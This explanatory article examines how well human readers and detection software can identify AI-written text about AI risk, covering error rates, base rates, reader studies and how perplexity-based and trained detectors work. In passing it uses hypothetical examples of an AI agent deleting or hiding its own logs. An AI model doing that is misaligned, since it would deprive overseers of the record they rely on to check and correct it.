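# Can readers and detectors reliably tell AI-written text about AI risk?

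## What counts as AI-written and how detection is scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent prose on almost any subject, including the dangers of AI. AI-risk text means news, essays, posts and comments about harms or dangers from AI systems. Some of it reports AI safety incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or acted in an unintended and potentially harmful way. People write some of this material, models write some, and people and models write much of it together. Researchers have studied for years whether readers or software can tell which is which, but mostly with other kinds of writing, such as student essays and peer reviews, so applying their results to AI-risk text requires some argument.

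The question matters here because readers of AI-risk text can rarely check what it tells them. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, the evidence is in logs that outsiders never see. Even the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks such events, has to start from press reports because many other incidents never become public, according to its *AI Incidents*. Ordinary readers are even further from the evidence. In a December 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, 36% of US adults said they go first to their preferred news organisation for more on a breaking story, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. Gallup polling from May 2026, covered in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), found that social media was the most common regular news source. Neither survey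 asked about AI incidents, but it seems fair to guess that most people learn of one through commentary on someone else's report, and that they fall back on cues about the source, which now include whether a person wrote the text.

### The range of AI involvement

People use AI in their writing to varying degrees, so text doesn't divide neatly into AI-written and human-written. Some people type every word unaided, while others write a draft and ask a model to fix the grammar. Someone might write in Portuguese and have a model translate, so that the thoughts are all the writer's but the model chooses all the English words. Others trade passages back and forth with a model, and some type a one-line prompt and post whatever comes back.

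*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) divides this range into four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. In the last class, the model receives only a topic or direction and chooses both the organisation and the wording. A simpler scheme considers only who chose the wording. Text is AI-written if a language model chose most of the wording, whoever supplied the ideas, and AI-assisted if a person and a model each chose a substantial part of it. Under this scheme, the proofread draft is still human-written and the translation from Portuguese is AI-written. However, Las Vergnas (2026) notes in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* that the documentation for Pangram, a commercial detector, puts AI translations outside the tool's scope.

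Researchers have not settled on a definition of AI-written text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects several from the literature. One covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a draft proofread by AI. Another covers only content that a model generated.

A lot of real writing also falls in the middle of the range. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write short pieces in an editor that logged every edit. The participants wrote some pieces alone, and for others they could ask a model to continue or revise their text. In the 362 texts the researchers kept, the model supplied an average of 51% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). The texts were about 460 words long and switched between human and machine wording about 23 times, or roughly once every twenty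 words. A text like that is almost exactly at the threshold for "mostly" AI-written, so one accepted suggestion could change how it is classified.

Yes-or-no verdicts differ in how they classify text that mixes human and AI writing. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical and scientific writing, groups AI-polished text with human text and reports only fully generated text as AI. Dycke and colleagues did the reverse when they scored commercial detectors, counting any output other than a plain "human", including "mixed", as AI. Both choices are defensible, but the same lightly edited post could be labelled human under one and AI under the other, and the AI label may lead to an accusation against the writer. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns of this risk for writers who use a model only to smooth their own prose. Regulators have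 allowed for a middle category. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes official EU icons that distinguish fully AI-generated content from partly modified content.

Finer categories help only to a point, because different writing processes can produce the same text. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers. One lets a model build an argument and accepts it without checking it, while the other works out the same argument in a long critical dialogue with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and receive the same sentences. No detector could separate the two, however many labels it had. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, states the point more formally. Every text has a production history, and whoever builds a detector applies a rule that reduces this history to a label. The detector then learns to predict the label from the words. Even a very accurate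 detector may be useless to someone who needs a different rule.

### Error rates and base rates

A detector is software that judges from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Given an agreed rule for classifying each text as AI-written or human-written, we can measure two kinds of detector error. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly calls AI-written. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses.

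The two rates pull against each other. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more AI text and also flags more people. Better software can improve the bargain, up to a limit. Schnell gives the standard result from decision theory for the case where both sources are equally common:

smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of human and AI text differ. It is 0 if people and models produce every possible text with the same probability, in which case no detector can beat a coin toss. It is 1 only if no text that a person might write could come from a model. For any value in between, even the best possible detector makes some errors. A longer text may provide more evidence and so raise TV, which is one reason to distrust verdicts on short comments.

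Both error rates start from a known source: given that a person wrote this, how often does the detector flag it? A reader with a flagged post has the opposite problem. The reader knows about the flag and wants to know the source. The probability that a flagged text really is AI-written is the positive predictive value, and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is the true share of AI-written texts in the collection being checked. Bayes' rule ties them together. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches (one minus the false negative rate) and *f* for the false positive rate,

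positive predictive value = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. For example, a detector might check 1,000 posts about AI risk, catching 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the human-written ones.

| AI-written posts among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
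| 100 (base rate 10%) | 90 | 9 | 90 / 99, about 91% |
| 10 (base rate 1%) | 9 | 9.9 | 9 / 18.9, about 48% |

A detector with the same error rates can be almost certainly right when it flags a text in one forum and right only about half the time in another. Schnell gives a starker classroom example, in which a hypothetical detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A flag from it is right 95% of the time if half the essays are AI-written, but only about 16% of the time if 1% are.

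When AI text is rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more AI text. In the second row of the table, catching every AI-written post would raise the 48% only to about 50%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 90%. To apply any of this, a reader needs a rough estimate of the base rate, and making that estimate is a separate problem.

Detectors often reduce all of this to one number. "98% AI-generated" looks like a positive predictive value, but Schnell points out that it may be a rescaled model score, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a comparison with some reference collection. Even a properly calibrated probability reflects the base rate of the collection on which the makers calibrated the tool. If half of that collection was AI-written and hardly any of the posts in a given forum are, the figure will overstate the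 probability that each post is AI-written.

The scores in research papers need the same caution. Many papers report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the share of AI text caught. Dycke and colleagues tested ten detectors on their logged texts, counting a document as AI-written if the model supplied at least half of it. Six of the ten flagged more than 98% of the documents that counted as human-written, yet they still scored 0.743. Flagging every document would give the same score, because about 59% of the documents counted as AI-written, so that rule is right 59% of the time and misses no AI text.

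The definition of "AI-written" also affects detection scores. Dycke and colleagues varied the cut-off from a 10% machine share to 50%, a range they consider plausible for real policies. The F1 score of one established detection method shifted by 0.07 on the least affected collection of texts and by as much as 0.8 on another, although neither the method nor the texts had changed.

### Many texts by one author

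A very low false positive rate does not protect someone who writes a lot. Pangram advertises a rate of 1 in 10,000. For a single post that is close to negligible. Over *n* human-written texts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

and for 750 texts at 1 in 10,000 this comes to about 7%. A columnist who files three pieces a week gets to 750 in under five years, a student might do so over a degree, and a busy forum commenter could manage it in one. Among 10,000 such authors, all of them innocent, roughly 720 would have at least one flagged text to explain. At a rate of 1 in 200, which Pangram says its competitor Turnitin advertises, the chance for each author is about 98%.

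A critic who wants to discredit someone's warnings about AI, or someone's dismissal of such warnings, can run everything that person has written through a detector and publish only the one text it flags. That result is the worst out of hundreds, but it looks like a test of a single text with a 1 in 10,000 false positive rate.

The formula assumes that errors on different texts are independent, which is probably wrong. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers, and all seven flagged the same 18. Errors seem to be concentrated in certain writing styles. If so, most authors face much less than a 7% risk, and a few, whose natural style resembles a model's, face much more. Five flags on one author would also be weaker evidence than five independent flags, since the same habit of style may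 have caused them all.

### Words, backing and truth

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, posted an essay on X warning that AI would soon upend most people's work. X's counter showed 73 million views within two days. In an interview published as QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), Shumer said he had given a model articles he admired, told it where he disagreed, and had it question him for over an hour before it helped with the phrasing. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported that the editor Jeffrey Bilbro called the essay "AI-generated word salad posted by someone with a vested interest" and said AI's effects would be more complicated than it implied. Bilbro was objecting to who chose the words, to Shumer's vested interest and to the accuracy of the claims, and these objections need separate answers.

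A detector addresses only one of these questions, who chose the words, and it provides only weak evidence about that. Schnell lays out the steps from a score to an accusation: the text resembles machine output, so a machine probably produced it, so this person used one, so this person broke a rule. Each inference needs evidence that the previous step does not provide.

A person can take responsibility for a claim even if a machine chose the words. When the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2026, readers ran it through Pangram and objected to the result. According to *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* (Dhawan, 2026), the opinion editor replied that the writing might not have been Druckenmiller's own but the ideas were. Schnell says that a model generated parts of his paper's early drafts, and he accepts full responsibility for the final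 version. The opposite is just as common online. Someone may write an alarming post by hand but publish it anonymously, so nobody answers for it if it turns out to be false.

Whether a text is true is a separate question from whether AI wrote it. Fortune (2026) argued in February that Shumer's essay rested on flawed assumptions, and that argument is equally strong whether or not he used AI to write it. Knowing that a human made a claim doesn't show that it is true either. In September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could end humanity, but readers had no way to check what he said. Fortune (2026) complained that he had given no evidence, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz asking for "actual proof and receipts".

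Authorship bears on truth in one kind of text, the first-hand account. A model might write a post in which an engineer describes watching an AI agent delete its own logs. A perfect detector would flag the post whether a real engineer told the model what happened and asked it to write the story up, or a stranger typed "write a whistleblower post about an AI agent". The testimony is as credible as the engineer in the first case, but worthless in the second because there is no witness.

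## How well readers recognise AI-written text

Human readers make the same two kinds of error as detectors. Many studies have measured both, and their results seem contradictory. In many experiments readers do about as well as chance, but in another, five readers voting together misjudged only one of 300 articles. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who the readers were, what they read, and whether anyone told them when they were wrong.

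### Early results near chance

A large early experiment found that people had almost no ability to recognise AI-written text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether personal profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites were written by a person or by AI. Some profiles came from real users and others from language models of the GPT-3 era. Participants named the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. Accuracy was 51.6% when they were paid for correct answers and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right.

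Those models are long obsolete, but the explanation for the failure is still useful. The participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, because they were making some of the same mistakes rather than guessing at random. They took bad grammar as a sign of AI, although profiles with grammatical problems were more likely to be human. They also suspected long words and unusual word pairs, which were more common in the human profiles. First-person sentences and mentions of family made a profile seem human but didn't predict whether it was.

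Nonsense and repetition, two of the cues readers used, were useful because both were more common in the AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark profiles for nonsense, repetition and bad grammar, without asking who wrote them. A simple rule that used only the marks for nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time, so the profiles held some usable evidence. People asked directly about authorship mostly missed it because they also relied on misleading cues. Those cues were easy to exploit. When the researchers selected AI profiles with the features that readers trusted, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written.

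### Readers who write with AI

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested newer models and looked for better readers. They took 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and the Associated Press. For each article, a model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the title and subtitle. The 300 articles came in five batches of 60, half human and half AI. Readers labelled each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision, without being told which answers were wrong.

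Nine people read the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the AI articles. The four who didn't use language models for writing, or didn't use them at all, caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52.5% of the human ones. The five who often used models for writing and editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, with average confidence ratings of 4.03 and 4.39.

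Only the five frequent users read the other four batches, which were meant to be harder. The averages below come from their individual scores.

| AI articles in the batch | AI articles caught, average reader | Human articles flagged, average reader | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 of 60 |
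| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid AI habits | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 of 60 |

The two groups looked at some of the same features but drew different conclusions. The four weak readers treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The weak readers also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true. They attributed neutral prose to AI, which can lead them to misjudge news articles because reporters write neutrally on purpose.

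The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They noticed sentences with "not only ... but also" and examples that always came in threes. About 22% of their explanations mentioned quotations, which in AI articles tended to sound formal and match the surrounding prose. One reader noticed the choice of names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

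These cues can also mislead. When the frequent users mistook human writing for AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically a word like "delve". One of the five relied heavily on contractions and slang as signs of a human author. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote more informally than GPT-4o, and this reader identified 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none of the AI articles in the last batch.

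Russell and colleagues' study doesn't show that people who use AI a lot can generally spot its writing, because it selected readers for performance to find out how good people can get. The researchers found one strong reader in a pilot study, then recruited ten more people who had professional backgrounds in writing or editing and frequently used models. Five of the ten passed a short test made of difficult articles, and four of those five scored at least 90% on the first batch. The other six recruits were not selected. The 92.7% figure comes from the same batch that the researchers used to choose the readers, so it somewhat overstates their ability, and the later batches are a fairer test.

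How someone uses AI may matter more than how often they use it. One of the four weak readers used chatbots every day, but not for writing. An editor who spends hours removing a model's overused phrases gets practice in recognising them, which asking for spreadsheet formulas doesn't provide.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A reader who calls every text AI-written will catch all the AI-written texts but also misjudge every human-written one. To compare readers fairly, we need to measure their skill separately from their tendency to suspect AI. Psychologists use the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), from signal detection theory for this.

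The theory assumes that each text gives the reader some impression of how machine-like it is. Impressions of human texts follow a bell curve, and impressions of AI texts follow another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The reader calls a text AI-written whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. It follows from the two measured rates:

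d′ = *z*(share of AI texts caught) − *z*(false positive rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. For the readers in the first batch of Russell and colleagues,

- did not write with AI: *z*(0.567) − *z*(0.525) = 0.17 − 0.06 ≈ 0.1
- often wrote with AI: *z*(0.927) − *z*(0.033) = 1.45 + 1.84 ≈ 3.3

With only four readers and 240 judgments, a d′ of 0.1 is indistinguishable from no skill. Across all five batches, the frequent users caught an average of 86.9% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7.

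Changing the threshold changes both error rates but not d′. Suppose each kind of reader became more careful and accused only 1% of human authors. A reader with a d′ of 3.3 would still catch about 83% of AI texts, while a reader with a d′ of 0.1 would catch about 1.3%, hardly more than the 1% of human authors accused. Telling unskilled readers to be more vigilant or more charitable changes which mistakes they make but doesn't make them better at distinguishing AI text from human text.

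### Why five readers beat one

The single error in 300 belongs to a majority vote of the five frequent users, and no individual came close to it. The best of them made 12 errors, catching 93.3% of the AI articles overall and wrongly flagging 1.3% of the human ones. Voting helps because three of the five have to make the same mistake on the same article before the group gets it wrong. If each reader errs with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability that the majority errs is

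10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

In the first batch, the average reader missed 7.3% of AI articles and mistook 3.3% of human articles for AI. From these rates, the formula gives a miss rate of about 0.35% for the group and a false positive rate of about 0.03%, or one human article in 3,000.

This depends on the readers' errors being independent, meaning that one reader's mistake on an article makes another's no more or less likely. If all five misjudged the same articles, voting would not improve accuracy. A rough batch-by-batch calculation from each reader's error rates predicts about 1.3 majority errors in the 300 articles if errors are independent, and there was one. With so few errors, some overlap is still possible, but the readers clearly did not all misjudge the same articles.

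The reason is probably that the five readers looked for different things. One looked at the flow of an article, another at whether the quotations sounded natural, and another at names. o1-pro's informal style fooled the reader who relied on contractions, but not the other four.

Voting improves accuracy very little when the individual readers have no skill. If five independent readers each flag 56.7% of AI texts and 52.5% of human ones, a majority of them would flag 62% of AI texts and 55% of human ones. Real groups may do worse, since Jakesch and colleagues found that untrained readers share some of their mistakes. If dozens of commenters agree that a post "sounds like ChatGPT", their agreement may be little more evidence than one such comment, particularly as the later commenters have read the earlier ones.

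### What the readers were judging

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also reported high scores, but with very different material. Its 19 participants, who all worked on language models or were studying them, judged texts in their native languages from 16 datasets covering nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

In most of these tests, though, the reader saw a human text and an AI text on the same subject and had to choose the human one. That's easier than judging a text alone, because each text shows what the other might have looked like. Signal detection theory says how much easier. For a reader without a bias toward either answer, with Φ as the reverse of *z*,

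accuracy on single texts = Φ(d′/2), accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

If we treat the whole study as pairs, the readers' 87.6% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, which would give them about 79% on single texts. Readers judged one text at a time in only two of the datasets, with 80% accuracy on Russian academic summaries and 50.1% on Arabic tweets. Someone scrolling through a feed also judges single texts, without a matching human version to compare.

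The results also depended heavily on genre. Readers usually found AI-written news easy to recognise, with accuracy between 80% and 100% across six languages. On Vietnamese Wikipedia text, their accuracy was at chance (50.7%) even when they compared texts in pairs, perhaps because models have trained on so much Wikipedia. The only English dataset consisted of peer reviews, which one undergraduate judged with 99.8% accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a single reader for many of the datasets, so it is hard to separate the reader's skill from the difficulty of the material.

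The readers said that human texts had more concrete detail, such as exact dates, names and numbers, and varied more in length, structure and mood. They said machine texts missed cultural and religious nuances. They also noticed that machine texts had bullet points, while human texts were often plain blocks. This formatting difference may partly come from how researchers collected the human texts, and anyone can delete bullet points before posting. When Wang and colleagues rewrote their prompts to ask for concrete detail and less formulaic structure, the same readers' accuracy fell to 72.5%.

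Accuracy is much lower with less specialised readers and a wider mix of genres. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them AI-written. About 59% of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality screening were correct. Structured and factual texts were easier to identify. Readers tended to call a text AI-written if they found it monotonous or poorly connected, but the reasons they gave were only very weakly related to whether they were right.

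JudgeGPT, a website where volunteers rate short news items, produced the most pessimistic result. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, analysed 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants and found no reliable difference between the ratings people gave to human and machine text. The data are too lopsided to support their conclusion that people cannot tell the two apart. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so if judgments were spread evenly across items, only about 46 concerned human text. A sample that small could easily miss a modest ability. The published counts also conflict, because the paper gives a minimum of five items per participant, which would require at least 5,270 judgments from 1,054 people.

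The same imbalance makes accuracy hard to interpret. If nearly every item is AI-written, the most suspicious participants will look like the most accurate ones. That may explain why two analyses from the same platform differ. *Can Humans Tell?* reported that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged sources more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). In a later analysis, *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that familiarity went with more suspicion but had almost no relationship with accuracy.

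In *Interrupting the Chain*, participants recognised 58.6% of false AI-written news items as machine-made, but only 44.6% of true ones. They may have assumed that items that sounded false were machine-written, which would not help them recognise accurate AI-written news, including news about AI. If five readers each had an independent 44.6% chance of recognising a true item as AI-written, a majority vote would lower that chance to 40%.

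Knowing the subject of a text doesn't seem to help readers much in telling whether AI wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, many of which tested professionals on material from their own fields. Medical school admissions readers correctly judged 56% of personal statements, and oral surgeons correctly judged 54% of full-length manuscripts in their specialty. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance on research abstracts.

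Only two of the review's 24 estimates for text were statistically above 50%, but Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two admissions raters who identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore didn't count as clearly above chance. An average near 50% can also hide a few readers who can tell the difference. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 professional translators three Italian short stories, two of them by ChatGPT. The average result was inconclusive, but a statistically significant 16.2% of the translators distinguished the ChatGPT stories from the human one.

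### Learning from mistakes

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) attributes the high scores in recent studies to some kind of training, "possibly informal". Earlier attempts to train readers had little success. In one from the GPT-3 period, summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), instruction raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues got a better result with a simpler method in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). They gave GPT-4o the openings of several hundred Czech texts and had it continue each one in the same style. Then 254 Czech speakers each saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the original and one from the model, and chose the human one. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned after every pair whether they had been right, but nobody told them what to look for.

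Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. Each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5% in the feedback group and had no detectable effect in the group without feedback. Feedback seems to have helped partly by correcting bad rules. Without it, people strongly tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and a few were wrong so consistently that they must have been applying some rule backwards. With feedback, the preference for the readable passage was weaker and no one was consistently wrong.

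Feedback changed readers' confidence even more than their accuracy. Without feedback, people did worse the more certain they felt, and they were right less than half the time when they were most confident. With feedback, the most confident answers were among the most accurate. This suggests that confidence is a useful sign of accuracy only when readers have had a chance to test their judgement. Milička and colleagues also found that how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. This is consistent with Russell and colleagues' study, in which one reader who used chatbots daily, but not for writing, performed poorly.

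It isn't clear why feedback worked here and not for Jakesch and colleagues. The pairs would have made errors easier to learn from. Modern chatbots may also have a recognisable style, while the older models, which the researchers had customised to produce profiles, may have had fewer consistent patterns to learn. Even with feedback, the Czech readers did far worse than the frequent users in the American study.

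| Study and readers | Task | Accuracy | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, general public | single profiles | 50–52% | 0–0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues, did not write with AI | single articles | 52% | 0.1 |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | pairs | 55% | 0.2 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues, mixed readers | single texts | 59% | 0.5 |
| Milička and colleagues, with feedback | pairs | 65% | 0.5 |
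| Wang and colleagues, language-model specialists | mostly pairs | 88% | 1.6 |
| Russell and colleagues, often wrote with AI | single articles | 95% | 3.3 |

The conversions assume that readers favoured neither answer, except in the study by Russell and colleagues, which reported both rates. They are rough, but they remove one apparent disagreement. The Czech readers with feedback scored 65%, against 59% for the readers in *TURING*, but their sensitivity was about the same because they compared pairs of texts, which is easier. Most of the remaining differences in sensitivity correspond to readers' experience with AI writing.

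### Seeming human and being human

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether warning writers about AI detection made their work seem more human, not how accurately readers recognise AI-written text. Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and told about half of them that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

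The experiment measured whose writing seemed more human, so the 54% is not a detection rate. All the writers had access to the chatbot and most had pasted in its text nearly word for word, so most pairs had no correct answer. Even the effect on how human the writing seemed is uncertain. The 1,999 judgments covered only 41 documents, and each judge contributed about eight judgments, so they are far from independent, as Tabach acknowledges. The usual significance test therefore overstates the evidence.

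One warned writer never messaged the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the overall figure drops from 54.1% to 52.1%, so much of the small effect came from someone who wrote unaided. This is only one writer, but the result hints that ordinary readers can sometimes notice unassisted writing when the alternative is mostly pasted from a chatbot.

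### Readers of AI news

None of these experiments used writing about AI risk. The professional articles in Russell and colleagues' study are the closest match to news reports about AI in language, length and editing, and the strong readers' main cues didn't depend on the subject. I expect their skill to carry over to reports and long essays. I'm less confident that it extends to short posts and comments, because they give readers much less text to judge and Russell and colleagues make no claim about them.

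Readers associate exact names and dates with human authors, but this cue may mislead them in first-hand accounts of AI safety incidents. An employee describing an incident anonymously has good reason to leave out such details, so a genuine account could seem AI-written. A model can also invent names and dates, which could make a fabricated account seem human.

An ordinary reader of AI news is in a worse position than most participants in these experiments, who knew that some of the texts might be AI-written. In one small study in Ramos's review, people correctly identified whether they were chatting with an AI or a person 85% of the time when the researchers had warned them that it might be an AI, and 52% of the time when they had not. In *Interrupting the Chain*, participants were right about the source 47.8% of the time when they answered within 34 seconds and 56.4% when they took longer,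 although Loth and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

When a reader with the error rates of Russell and colleagues' weaker group suspects that a post is AI-written, that suspicion is almost worthless as evidence. If 10% of a forum's posts are AI-written, the suspicion raises the chance that the post is one of them from 10% to just under 11%. Confidence doesn't make the suspicion more reliable, since the most confident Czech readers did badly without feedback.

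Someone who writes and edits with AI every day may do much better. At the frequent users' average rates over all five batches, a reader who suspected a post in the same forum would be right about 63% of the time. That's a good reason to look more closely at the post, but more than a third of accusations would be against human authors. A frequent user who reads 40 human-written posts a week would wrongly suspect about two of them. Asking four other experienced readers to judge a post without hearing each other's opinions would help far more than rereading it.

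Many people who follow AI closely also use it heavily, so they may be better than the general public at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviewers who suspect that books about AI and machine learning are AI-written, and leaves open whether they are recognising AI text or misjudging human authors. Heavy use alone doesn't prove skill, since most recruits in Russell and colleagues' screening had the right experience and still fell short. Readers can only find out how skilled they are by testing themselves on texts whose origin they can check.

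They would also have to keep testing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro have all been superseded, and the words and names that helped readers recognise their text may not work for their successors. The reader who relied on contractions caught 93% of one model's paraphrased articles but 17% of the next model's, and without feedback had no way of knowing that anything had changed.

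## How detection software works and how often it errs

The best human readers recognise AI-written text by habits such as overused words and quotations that all sound alike. Detection software also relies on habits but measures them numerically. Some detectors measure how easily a language model can predict a text. Others are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. Both work on ordinary text, whereas a watermark check looks for a pattern that the model's maker deliberately added.

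### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one, usually one of the likelier ones. Its text therefore tends to consist of words that another model would also have considered likely. People choose unlikely words more often. Perplexity expresses this as a number. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

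where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *w*ᵢ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

A model might give the five words in "The agent deleted its logs" probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/50, 1/5 and 1/20, counting each word as one token. Their product is 1 in 5 million, and the perplexity is the fifth root of 5 million, about 22. If the last word were "grandmother", with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity would be about 120. A single odd word can change the result that much in a short text but would hardly matter in a long article.

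The simplest detector computes a text's perplexity with any available language model and flags the text if the score is below some threshold. It needs no training examples, but it makes mistakes when a text is predictable for some other reason. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which looks machine-written because language models have seen it in training and predict its words easily. A widely reprinted open letter about AI risk could cause the same error.

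The opposite error comes from unusual prompts. If someone asks for a fable in which an AI agent hides its logs in a goulash recipe, the word "paprika" will surprise any model that hasn't seen the request, even though a model wrote it. Comparison methods such as Binoculars, a detector from 2024, try to correct for this. Binoculars uses two similar models, A and B, and computes

score = (average surprise of A at the actual words) / (average surprise of A at the words B would have predicted)

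The surprise at a word is −ln *p*, so the numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. For the denominator, the program averages A's surprise over every possible next token at each position, weighting each token by the probability B gives it. This estimates how surprising the next word would be if a model were writing from that point. A low score suggests that AI wrote the text.

With made-up numbers, the goulash fable might have an actual surprise of 4.0 and an expected surprise of 4.7, for a score of 0.85. A human post on a familiar subject might have 3.0 and 2.9, for a score of 1.03. Perplexity alone would make the fable look more human than the post (55 against 20), but the ratio correctly makes the post look more human.

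DetectGPT instead generates many slightly altered versions of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the alterations, as a model's own wording tends to be. Emi and Spero found that DetectGPT did so badly on their test texts that they left it out of most of their comparisons.

These methods have to use one model's probabilities in place of another's, because many leading models aren't released for outsiders to run. Emi and Spero think this may explain why GPTZero, a commercial detector, did best on open models and badly on GPT-4 in their 2024 tests. They had an interest in the result, since they founded the rival company Pangram. But the field has also moved away from these methods. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recent detection competitions, methods like Binoculars often serve as the baseline, and the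 top entries are frequently trained classifiers.

### Training a classifier on matched texts

A classifier trained on human and AI texts will learn any difference between the two sets, including differences that have nothing to do with authorship. If the human texts were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI texts mostly essays, it could score well by recognising essays. To prevent this, Pangram pairs each human text with a similar AI-written one. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes the "mirror prompts" used to generate the AI versions. For a review, the model writes another review of the same business, with the same star rating and about the same length. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the original and then writes an essay of similar length under that title.

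Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that few could contain AI text. Generating an AI-written twin for each would have cost far too much, and most of the twins would have taught the classifier little. It could separate nearly all the pairs after a few examples, and a network learns very little from examples it already gets right.

The developers trained a first version of the classifier on a smaller set and ran it over the large pool of human documents to find the ones it wrongly called AI-written. Language models then wrote a counterpart to each of those documents, and the developers retrained the classifier with both the originals and the counterparts. This procedure, called hard negative mining, concentrates the training on human writing that resembles machine writing, which is where false accusations come from.

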